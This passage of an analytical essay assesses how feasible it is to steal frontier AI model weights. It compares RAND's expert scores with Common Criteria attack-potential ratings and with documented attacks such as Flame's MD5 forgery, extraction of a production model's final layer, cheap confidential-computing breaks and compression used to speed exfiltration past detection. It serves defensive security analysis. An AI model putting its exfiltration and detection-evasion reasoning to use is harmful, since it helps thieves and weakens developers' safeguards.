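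The same team asked experts how long a professional tester would need to find a zero-day (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012, *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*). The experts thought two weeks would give at least an even chance of finding a serious one, whichever of the study's protections the software had. For some kinds of software, they thought one working week would give a 95 per cent chance.

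RAND's experts were more cautious. They gave OC2 a 2 for finding and using a zero-day, although an OC2 operation lasts several weeks. The two results may still be compatible, because RAND's attacker has to find a flaw in something the target uses and then use it to get closer to the weights.

Those studies report estimates, and testing experts on seed questions doesn't prove that their other answers are right. Baltic Cyber Shield, a cyber defence exercise, offered a rare chance to compare predictions with results. Sixteen attackers tried to break into networks that six teams were defending. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated how likely an attack was to succeed under eight sets of conditions, one of which roughly matched the exercise.

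In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) used the experts' answers to build a prediction model. It gave the attackers an 80 per cent chance of success, but only 56 of 169 attempts (33 per cent) succeeded. On RAND's scale, the prediction would be a borderline 5 and the actual rate a 2. Even the lowest of the 15 estimates, 50 per cent, was too high. Other participants looked better qualified on paper than the person who gave that estimate, who had 13 years of experience and a self-rated expertise of 3 out of 5.

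The test was far from perfect. One participant claimed no expertise, and the success rate varied from 6 per cent on one type of system to 78 per cent on another. More importantly, the questionnaire didn't define an attack precisely. The attackers broke into every type of system at least once, so a participant who took "an attack" to mean a series of attempts could reasonably have predicted close to 100 per cent. The same events could justify a score of 2 or 5, depending on what counts as one attack. RAND's definition is clearer, because each score covers a whole operation, but an expert who pictured a single attempt would still have given too low a score.

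Choosing experts by seniority doesn't solve the problem. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013) analysed four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants and found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or self-rated expertise. People whose answers were close to the consensus did tend to be better calibrated, with an average correlation of 0.41. This gives moderate support to RAND's "center of mass" and suggests that the scores the experts agreed on are more reliable. But a whole group can be wrong in the same direction, as the exercise showed.

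For a later paper, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) used unmodified, ready-made attack tools in 1,223 attempts to break into machines. Only eight attempts succeeded, all with the same tool. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adjust their tools.

That makes RAND's OC1 score of 3 for known flaws on out-of-date machines seem high. But the score describes the most capable amateurs, who can make many attempts in several days and can now use AI models to do much of the adjusting.

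Experts can disagree because they imagine different attacks, so a clear description of the threat ought to help. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* found strong signs that raters with the most expertise agreed more when descriptions were more structured, although non-experts seemed to do better with ordinary ones. RAND's panelists were experts, so this finding supports RAND's decision to give them all detailed definitions. Less certain raters in the test also tended to rate threats as less severe. If unsure experts rate feasibility lower too, RAND's scores for unfamiliar attacks may be too low.

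Some researchers have also started to ask language models. In the study by Murray and colleagues, these simulated experts and the human ones gave similar estimates of attackers' chances of success, but the simulated experts often predicted that AI would have a much smaller effect on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about the most capable AI systems.

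The similar probabilities don't show that either group was right, because nobody compared them with real attacks. They may be similar only because the model learned from the same articles as the humans. Language models would be easy to test, since they can answer hundreds of seed questions, but researchers would have to use questions whose answers weren't in the models' training data.

### What RAND could have added

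RAND used several safeguards from stricter methods. It consulted people with different backgrounds, defined its terms in writing, held several rounds, let the experts challenge one another and reported where they disagreed. But it doesn't describe using seed questions, weighting experts by their tested performance or holding a private final vote after the workshops. It also didn't require every expert to answer every question.

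Some of these omissions have good reasons. Seed questions work only when researchers know the answers, and the facts about top state operations are either secret or unknown. Researchers could easily write questions about ransomware, but an expert who follows crime statistics may know nothing about how a foreign service recruits an engineer. Cooke's method would also have required 570 numbers from each expert, three for each of the 190 ratings, in addition to the seed questions, and few senior officials would have agreed to that.

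RAND didn't need such precision to apply its 20 per cent threshold. A lighter method also let people with secret knowledge contribute a judgement without revealing the evidence for it. Experience and confidence are poor guides to calibration, so without testing the experts, RAND would have had little basis for giving some more weight than others.

Other safeguards would have taken little effort. RAND could have asked for a private score after each workshop discussion and published the number of opinions and the range behind every score. Recording an expert's uncertainty need not take long. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) describes a method in which people record both a rating and its uncertainty by drawing a single ellipse on a scale. Students and researchers liked the method when they tried it on restaurants in Nottingham, and 39 security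 professionals then took part in the main exercise.

Publishing the scores by professional background would be riskier, because the panel had only two insider-threat experts and readers might work out who gave which scores. But RAND could have combined the smaller groups and still shown whether the experts from national security rated OC5 differently from everyone else.

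## Scoring an attack by the effort it needs: Common Criteria and car security

RAND's experts had to picture an attacker and judge in one step whether a method would work. Laboratories that certify secure products first add up the time, skill, information, access and equipment an attack takes. They then compare this total, called the attack potential, with what a particular kind of attacker could supply.

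The method comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The International Organization for Standardization also publishes this manual as ISO/IEC 18045, with the same content according to Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme is also based on Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

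AI developers may rely on products that laboratories test in this way, such as hardware security modules, which are tamper-protected devices that store encryption keys. If a module holds the key to a developer's encrypted weights, a thief who already has the encrypted files needs only that key to decrypt the weights.

### Five factors and a total

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, 10 for up to three, 13 for up to four, 15 for up to five, 17 for up to six, 19 for anything longer |
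| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack can't work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands its algorithms, its hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs experts from quite different fields, such as cryptography and physically manipulating chips.

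A manufacturer shares restricted information with other companies under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals know critical information. Anyone can get specialised equipment with reasonable effort, but bespoke equipment may be custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than 100, and anything beyond that is "difficult". If the owner changes a key every week, an attack that takes two weeks has no window. A developer can protect the key in a module this way but not the weights, because a stolen model still works after a key is changed.

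Evaluators list the possible attacks on a product, calculate a total for each and run tests where they can't be sure from theory alone. The successful attack with the lowest total determines how strong the product is.

| Total | Attacker needed for the attack | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
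| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. An attack worth 22 points needs a High attacker, so a product that can be defeated by it resists attackers only up to Moderate. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators don't have to test attacks that need a stronger attacker than the certificate covers. A certificate can therefore leave out the strongest attackers, whereas RAND rates all five classes.

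The total measures the effort an attack needs, not its probability. A RAND score combines three chances, and attack potential covers only one of them, the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. Evaluators score an attack that works, so they assume the weakness exists. They leave motivation out of the points because, except in extreme cases, it is hard to turn into a probability. The table also leaves out luck, though an evaluator can cite an attack's reliance on an unlikely event as a reason to change its rating.

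### Extracting a key from a hardware module

Suppose a team extracts a key from a module that nobody has broken before. A year later, after the team has published its method, someone else repeats the attack on another module of the same type.

| Factor | New research | Points | Repeating the published attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months | 7 | Up to one month | 4 |
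| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive | 7 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | Beyond High | 28 | Moderate | 15 |

The attack on the same module now scores 13 points lower, so the module resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers instead of High ones. Seven of the 13 points come from the design information, which the second attacker doesn't have to obtain.

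For breaking into protected hardware, RAND's scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. They fit the first total well, since new research of this kind seems to need a state's resources. The 1 for OC3 is more doubtful given the second total. The published attack needs a proficient person and specialised equipment, which European smartcard rules price at €10,000 to €200,000. That is beyond OC2's budget of $10,000 but well within the $1 million of an OC3 gang. If a developer uses a module with a published weakness, a gang's chance could be well above 20 per cent, provided it has access to the module for long enough.

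### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives an attack one total, so evaluators have to decide whether to score the first success or a later one. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately. According to the French test laboratory CESTI LETI, smartcards got their own table partly because the state of the art was moving extremely quickly and powerful attacks weren't necessarily costly.

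The current rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
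| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the card | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, most closely held 9/not practical |
| Number of cards | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test cards | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (finding only) |

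The person who finds the attack writes a script, and the rules assume that a different person then follows it. Suppose the attack disturbs a chip with a flash of light at the right moment. The finder may need weeks to discover where and when to aim the light, but the follower can read both in the script. The evaluator adds the points for the two phases because the complete attack requires both.

Time adds more points in the second phase, probably because a criminal has to spend it again on every card. If the first phase reveals a master key that all the cards share, the second phase adds no points.

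ENISA calls the assumption that finders share everything a worst case, and points out that rival criminal organisations may not. For weight theft, one attacker could easily carry out both phases. A state could buy the same type of module a developer uses, practise on it in its own laboratory and then attack the developer's.

Hardware security modules have a table of their own, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The new attack on the module comes out differently there, under these assumptions:

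- Finding it takes over a month (5), an expert (2), sensitive information (3), one working sample (2), specialised equipment (3) and unlimited access to the attacker's own module (0). That makes 15.
- Repeating it takes up to a month (4), a proficient person (1), public information (0), the victim's fully operational module (4), specialised equipment (4) and two weeks of access (5). That makes 18.

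The total is 33. The thresholds are different too:

| Strongest attacker the product resists | General method | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more |

The module resists High attackers under the general method until someone publishes the attack, but under the specialised method it resists only Moderate attackers even before publication, because the total is two points too low for High. If the researchers had needed three working samples instead of one, the total would have been 35 and the module would have reached High. A buyer who sees "High" on a certificate may want to ask which table the laboratory used.

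Other groups have adopted the same approach. PSA Certified (2025), another certification scheme for chips, scores similar factors. OpenPRoT, an open hardware security project, uses the smartcard factors in its *Threat Model* to describe the attackers it expects. Attack specialists at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association, were still using the smartcard bands in May 2026.

### From effort to feasibility in cars

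Carmakers have to consider attacks while designing a vehicle. Under their cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, they rate how feasible each attack path is, meaning how easily someone could carry out its steps. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that feasibility is high for an attack that takes low effort and very low for one that takes very high effort, with medium and low ratings in between.

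Analysts can reach the rating in three ways, the most detailed of which uses the five Common Criteria factors. Design software from No Magic, for example, lets the user pick a level for each factor and adds up the corresponding values from ISO/IEC 18045. If the attacker labels map to feasibility ratings in the obvious way, attacking the hardware module through new research has very low feasibility, and repeating the published attack has medium feasibility.

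A quicker option borrows from CVSS, a public system for rating software flaws. Version 3 of CVSS calculates exploitability by multiplying four numbers and a constant:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each number is higher when the attack is easier. For instance, the attack vector is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.20 for one that requires physical contact. According to a software model from TH Nürnberg, a German technical university, the standard recommends rating a score of 2.96 to 3.89 as high, 2.00 to 2.95 as medium, 1.06 to 1.99 as low and 0.12 to 1.05 as very low.

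The simplest option is to rate feasibility by the attack vector alone. Feasibility is high for an attack over a wide network, medium for one from a neighbouring network, low for one that needs local access and very low for one that needs physical contact.

Neither shortcut distinguishes an attack that needs new research on the module from one that is already published. The third option rates both very low because they are physical. Under CVSS, the easiest physical attack scores 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91, which is also very low. Both shortcuts therefore rate every physical attack very low, however easy it becomes.

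CVSS also ignores the effort needed to find a flaw. A remote flaw that is simple to use and requires no action from a user scores 3.89, or high, even if an expert team spent a year looking for it. If an employee first has to click a link, the score drops to 2.84, or medium. RAND's experts, by contrast, rated social engineering as more feasible for amateurs (3) than finding and using a zero-day (1). CVSS is reasonable for sorting known flaws, but it is a poor guide to who could steal weights.

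A sound rating doesn't guarantee that anyone tests for the attack. Mao (2025), of the test laboratory Applus+, considers the rules for security boxes mature and effective, and sees a close parallel between these boxes and the control units in cars. But Mao also reports that car projects sometimes consider hardware attacks in the analysis and then drop them from the tests, and that budgets can be very limited.

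### How far evaluators can rely on the points

According to the Common Criteria manual, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Some look odd. An attack that takes an amateur more than six months, with ordinary tools, public information and unlimited access, scores 19 points, which is rated Moderate. Needing a machine so expensive that few laboratories own one adds only 7 points. Time adds at most 19 points, so a seven-month project and a ten-year one score the same.

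The specialised tables also differ from each other. Needing an expert to find an attack adds 5 points for a smartcard but only 2 for a security box. The smartcard rules classify a high-end focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rewire a chip, as bespoke, while the security-box rules list such machines as specialised. Some of these differences may have good technical reasons, since opening a metal case takes different skills from reading a chip, but they mean that points from different tables aren't comparable.

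Even the manual's own example doesn't quite follow its table. In it, an attacker guesses a PIN of at least four digits at a terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average. The manual describes this as a job for a layman within days, "given easy access", and scores it 1. But the table gives 1 point for the time and 1 for easy access, for a total of 2. Since "easy" means less than a day and the guessing takes longer, moderate access might be more accurate, which would raise the total to 5. The manual also calls the attack too weak for a Basic rating, although its table labels everything from 0 to 9 Basic.

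These differences don't change the PIN's rating, because scores of 1, 2 and 5 are all in the lowest band. Small disagreements matter more near a boundary between bands. The repeated attack on the hardware module scores 15. An evaluator who thought it needed two months and an expert would score it 21, which would move the module from resisting Enhanced-Basic attackers to resisting Moderate ones.

Expert raters in the test of structured threat descriptions agreed more when the descriptions had more structure. This suggests that fixed factors help raters agree, but the evidence is indirect because the raters weren't choosing points from these tables. A direct test would have several laboratories score the same attack independently.

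The certification process settles many disagreements before anyone outside sees them. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, the evaluators must justify each value, and the developer can challenge it. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The final total is therefore partly negotiated, like RAND's "center of mass", but the evaluators must record a reason for every part of it. Certification bodies also keep detailed example ratings, which they don't publish with the rules.

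Chip and card manufacturers help maintain the smartcard rules, along with laboratories and certifiers. Manufacturers know the attacks and the equipment market very well, but they also benefit when attacks on their products look difficult, so it matters that the certification body makes the final decision.

### Trying the method on stolen weights

An AI developer could use the points to record why it considers an attack difficult. RAND's score of 2 for OC4 on protected hardware doesn't show whether the obstacle is skill, access or equipment. Writing out the points for each factor, as in 7+6+7+4+4, shows how much each one adds to the difficulty, and a reader who disagrees can challenge a single number.

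The record is also easy to revise, whereas RAND would have to ask its experts again. Suppose an AI model cuts the research on the module from two months to two weeks and lets a proficient person do an expert's work. The total falls from 28 to 20, and the attack now needs a High attacker instead of one beyond High.

The two methods also differ on where an attack ends. ENISA's security-box rules require evaluators to score the whole path until the attacker reaches something of value, such as the key. Evaluators may not score each step and add the results, because that would count the same expert or machine several times. For a company that wants to know about complete thefts, this works better than RAND's separate steps. But someone has to describe the whole path in advance, and a large company network has far more paths than a sealed box.

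Comparing the totals with RAND's attacker classes exposes a bigger problem. The Common Criteria manual suggests running imagined attackers through the table to decide how much resistance a product needs. With fairly generous assumptions, three of RAND's classes come out like this:

- OC1 has a week (1), a proficient person (3), public information (0), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 5, or Basic.
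- OC2 has a month (4), an expert (6), public information (0), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 14, or Moderate.
- OC3 has three months (10), multiple experts (8), public information (0), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 26, or Beyond High.

A well-organised gang already scores above the top of the scale, so the bands can't separate it from OC4 or OC5, the classes that RAND's experts found hardest to judge. The gang may still defeat a product that resists High attackers, because a product can keep its certificate even if an attack worth 25 points defeats it.

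ENISA notes that smartcard evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, whereas an OC5 operation can last for years. Evaluators can estimate that an attack would take longer than they spent testing, but they need measurements to support the estimate.

Comparing totals can also mislead when an attacker lacks one thing the attack requires. An attack that needs critical information (11), an expert (6) and a month (4) scores 21, less than the gang's 26. But if the gang can't get the information, its extra time and equipment may not help. The manual allows for some substitution, since an attacker can sometimes replace inside knowledge with months of reverse engineering. An analyst should therefore compare the factors one by one before relying on the sum.

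The method is poorly suited to bribery. Suppose a thief spends a month (4) finding and approaching an engineer, needs no technical skill (0), learns from restricted information who can reach the weights (3), needs easy access (1) and uses a telephone (0). That makes 8 points, the lowest band, so bribery looks like something any amateur could do. But RAND's experts rated it 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3. The scoring leaves out the size of the bribe, the recruiter's skill with people, the risk of arrest and the chance that the engineer refuses.

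The specialised rules cover insiders, but mostly as a source of information about a product. The security-box rules list social engineering as a way to learn about a device's internal design, and the smartcard rules include collusion to obtain secrets or special test samples. This makes sense for a card that anyone can buy, but an employee at an AI developer may be able to hand over the weights themselves.

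State powers cause a different difficulty, because the same attack can take a state less effort than other attackers, so no single total describes it for both. Tampering with a server on its way to a data centre, for example, might score 12 points before access is counted. An ordinary thief who needs the server for a month has a "difficult" window, which adds 10 points and brings the total to 22, or High. A state that can hold the shipment at customs for as long as it likes arguably has unlimited access, which adds no points, so its total stays at 12, or Enhanced-Basic. The Soviet operation against American typewriters relied on this kind of access.

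Tools that an attacker has already paid for are harder still to score. ENISA's rules do cover attacks that become common knowledge. When evaluators develop a new kind of attack and later reuse it on other products, they count the development time and expertise only until a date that the certification body sets. This works well among laboratories that share what they know.

A certification body can't set a date for an attack it doesn't know about. If a state has secretly worked out how to open the hardware module while attacking an earlier target, its remaining effort may be close to the 15 points for repeating a published attack, while everyone else would still score the attack at 28. If no evaluator has thought of the attack, it won't be on the list, and the module could keep a certificate that gives little assurance against that state.

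RAND's classes handle this better because they account for the infrastructure and tools OC4 and OC5 attackers already have. A developer could apply this idea by recording two totals for each attack, one for an attacker starting from nothing and one for an attacker that already has the tool. The second total would depend on a guess about which tools a state has, so the developer would again need the kind of expert judgement RAND relied on.

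## Laboratory demonstrations and attacks seen in the field

Rating an attack requires some reason to think it works, which may be a calculation, a laboratory experiment or a break-in that investigators have traced to a spy agency. RAND chose which methods to list mainly by whether anyone had used them successfully. A feasibility score must also reflect who could repeat the attack and how often it would succeed.

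### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What a rater can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Nothing known rules the attack out | Whether anyone can make it work, and at what cost |
| Proof of concept in a laboratory | A team with these resources can exploit the weakness under the stated conditions | Whether real targets have the weakness and attackers can reach it |
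| Demonstration on a production system | At least one real system had the weakness, and outsiders could reach it | Whether other systems have it, and whether an attacker would take the risk |
| Confirmed operational use | A real attacker was able and willing, and the target was vulnerable | How often such attacks fail, and whether weaker attackers could manage them |

A feasibility score combines three chances, and a laboratory result is evidence mainly about one of them, the attacker's ability. A demonstration on a production system is also evidence that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. Only operational use also shows that an attacker was willing to go ahead. None of these kinds of evidence gives a success rate, so a rater can't choose between a 2 and a 5 from even a confirmed case.

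A laboratory demonstration or real attack is evidence about only some attacker classes. If a university team breaks a chip with a $1,000 device, a gang of ten professionals (OC3) could probably learn to do the same. A lone professional (OC2) could afford the device but may not be able to use it until someone publishes a tool. A state operation shows what OC4 or OC5 can do but is weak evidence of what gangs can do. States may also have attacks that no one has published. According to RAND, IBM had discovered one powerful code-breaking technique by 1974, more than a decade before academics published it.

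### MD5, from theory to espionage

Attacks on MD5 went through all four stages in about six years. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, sign the fingerprint of a certificate. If two certificates have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

Researchers produced the first such matches, called collisions, in 2004. According to CWI, a Dutch research centre, these posed no serious immediate threat because of technical limits on the files that could collide. A more flexible method followed in 2007. At the end of 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had forged a certificate that all common browsers trusted. A commercial certificate authority had signed an ordinary website certificate for them, and the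 signature was also valid for a second certificate that made them an authority, which would have let them impersonate any secure website.

To make the forgery, the team needed a certificate authority that still used MD5 and whose serial numbers and dates they could predict. Stevens writes that they found one where these were easy to predict. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Finney, 2008), a mailing-list post about the result, lists six authorities that were still using MD5. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected relied on MD5, and a single company had issued 97 per cent of those.

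According to *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, the team used 215 PlayStation 3 consoles for about a day per attempt and succeeded on the fourth. With a later improvement, a day's work on rented cloud computers would have cost $2,000. The certificate authorities stopped using MD5 within hours of the public presentation. A rater who gave this attack a high score in December 2008 might therefore reasonably have lowered it in January.

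In May 2012, investigators announced the discovery of Flame, espionage software that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It could spread by posing as a genuine Windows update because Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service that still signed with MD5, which allowed Flame's makers to forge a certificate. They apparently did so in February 2010, 14 months after the public demonstration of this kind of forgery and 27 months before the discovery was announced. Anyone who waited for proof of operational use would have underrated the attack for more than two years.

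Flame also shows the risk of judging attackers by how clever their work looks. Stevens found that Flame's makers had used a previously unknown variant of the attack, perhaps one they had begun developing before his team published its own code in June 2009. In its first announcement, CWI said the design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Matt Blaze, a cryptographer quoted in Network Computing, thought the unpublished technique made it more likely that a large state was responsible, but he would have expected intelligence agencies to be reluctant to expose it.

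Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that each collision in the Flame attack took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. They considered this within reach of academic groups, though it was about 27 times as much computation as they estimated for the best published method. They concluded that the attack required real expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques.

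Flame's makers probably needed many attempts. Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says* reports Sotirov's estimate that the attack cost 10 to 100 times as much as the 2008 attack. Stevens agreed that the timing made it much more expensive but thought too little was known about the method to estimate the cost. Scaling the $2,000 cloud estimate by the amount of computation gives roughly $4,300 per attempt, so a hundred attempts would have cost about $430,000, which is within an OC3 gang's budget.

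The case that a state built Flame therefore rests mostly on other evidence, such as its carefully chosen targets and the rest of its software. Malware analysts were nearly certain that one or more states had developed it, but CWI says any knowledgeable attacker could have exploited the same weakness from June 2009, when the code became public. RAND's feasibility scores for breaking encryption or authentication are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. The modest gap between the scores for gangs and states fits this history well.

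RAND lists the Flame forgery both as an example of breaking encryption and as an example of obtaining a secret that a whole protocol relies on. Readers who count examples to judge how well the evidence supports each row would count this operation twice.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how processors save time by guessing what work comes next. A program can exploit the traces of wrong guesses to read data that it shouldn't see. Researchers disclosed the flaws in 2018, and a large share of the world's computers were affected. Yet RAND says it is uncertain how widely attackers have used them. The first weaponised exploit turned up only in 2021, according to RAND, and its discovery doesn't show that anyone was attacked with it.

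One possible reason for the lack of known cases is that the attacker usually has to be running code on the victim's machine already, and by then often has easier options. The Defense Science Board observed that strong attackers choose the simplest method that works, which would apply here. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because they leave little trace in ordinary logs. Since mass attacks tend to come to light, the lack of known cases is decent evidence that criminals don't use these flaws on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence against a few careful state operations.

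RAND lists the two flaws under known flaws without a complete fix, a method it scores 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Those two flaws alone can't justify such high scores. The same row includes flaws in products for remote access to company networks, which attackers exploit within days of a patch. These cases support the scores much better, but they don't show whether a thief could read weights through a processor flaw. A developer that shares no machines with strangers may rarely face the conditions that Spectre requires.

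### One layer of a production model

Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. RAND's experts disagreed on how plausible it is, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The best evidence comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), who attacked commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 each. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost up to $2,000.

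The attack needed only ordinary customer access, but it relied on details about word probabilities that the developers' systems returned with their answers. OpenAI and Google changed their systems after the researchers warned them. The attack also recovered only the final layer. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal width of 10,000, that layer would hold a billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of the total. The method works because the final layer has an unusually simple relationship to the output, so it does not offer a way of extracting the other layers one by one.

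The score for extraction depends largely on whether recovering one layer counts as success. RAND scores it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 through OC5. If any recovered weights count, those scores were far too low for the systems of early 2024, because an amateur could afford the attack once the method was public. But nothing in the paper shows that even OC5 could get a working model, if that is what the thief needs. RAND's definition requires an attack to contribute directly to stealing the weights, but doesn't specify whether one layer is enough.

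RAND also cites researchers who extracted the secret key from an old mobile-phone algorithm by querying it repeatedly, even though its designers had tried to prevent this. But that key was 128 bits long, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so the attack is a weak analogy for stealing a complete model.

### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory while the processor works on it. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and running in protected mode. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production use. RAND included it in its fourth security level, "when available".

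Three attacks published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access could cheaply defeat the leading versions of confidential computing by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

- De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Battering RAM*, used a $50 device on servers with an older type of memory. They could read protected data on Intel's system and undermine the protection on AMD's.
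- Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025), in *WireTap*, spent less than $1,000 and extracted the key that an Intel server uses to sign its attestations.
- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extended the approach to the newer memory in current servers, for a similar price. They obtained keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that forged attestations could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

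Intel and AMD responded that their products don't protect against such physical attacks. That is accurate, but it doesn't help a developer who bought them to keep weights safe from a data centre's own staff.

The researchers demonstrated these attacks in the laboratory on real, up-to-date hardware that they controlled. The demonstrations show that equipment costs no longer keep attackers out, but not that an attacker can spend time alone with a developer's server. RAND scores direct physical access to sensitive systems at 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3, which includes insiders. If an OC3 attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting to the server and then a 50 per cent chance of making the published attack work, the overall chance of success would be 25 per cent, which corresponds to a score of 2. RAND's score of 1 for OC3 on breaking into protected hardware therefore looks too low for a developer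 that relies on encrypted memory.

The danger is greater when a customer or partner runs the model independently on its own machines, a case RAND considers. A developer might release the weights only to a machine that attests it is protected. An owner who can forge that attestation already has all the physical access the attack needs, so the main obstacle is gone. The same experiment therefore justifies a large change in the score for a machine in the attacker's own building, but only a small one for a guarded data centre.

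### Leaks through compression and hardware implants

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a thief could shrink a model before moving it off a machine. A company that compresses its own model needs it to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a badly degraded copy and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

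They shrank a small open model to a sixteenth of its size and restored it with a loss of only 1.6 per cent on a general-knowledge test. They also thought that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Their estimate of the effect on a theft uses a simple formula. If defenders have a chance p of noticing the thief each day and the transfer takes T days, then:

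chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − p)^T

With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 160 days to transfer the file has a 20 per cent chance of finishing. Making the file 16 times smaller cuts the transfer to 10 days and raises that chance to 90 per cent.

Only the compression was demonstrated in the laboratory, and the theft was calculated. The calculation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and reached unencrypted weights, which is most of the work of stealing them. The gain would also be smaller if the developer already stored the model in compressed form. If the stored model were a quarter of its original size, the attacker would need to shrink it only fourfold to reach the same final size.

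This paper doesn't require a change to any of RAND's 190 scores, but it matters for limits on outgoing data. Dean's forecast assumed that a thief must move about 2 terabytes in a month. With sixteenfold compression, the thief could move the same weights over the same connection in under two days. A developer that sets its limit based on the uncompressed size of the weights may therefore have much less time to catch a thief than it expects.

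*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) tests a malicious change to a chip's design that hides weights in a device's normal wireless signals. With a good connection, a nearby receiver could collect the largest of the four models tested within two hours. However, these were small models for tasks such as recognising images, and the prototype did not include the AI chip, so the weights were supplied from elsewhere.

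The attacker would have to control the chip's design or manufacture, or pay someone who does, which suggests OC4 or OC5. The technique leaks one byte per transmission, so at 1,000 transmissions a second, a terabyte would take about 32 years, but a 16-byte encryption key would take a fraction of a second. The paper therefore gives a frontier developer more reason to worry about keys leaking by radio than about weights. Servers in a data centre may also have no wireless transmitter to exploit.

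### Distillation after the accusations of 2026

In 2024, RAND scored the feasibility of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for its five classes of attacker. Its examples were a research paper and a Microsoft testing tool, so the scores rested on demonstrations and expert opinion.

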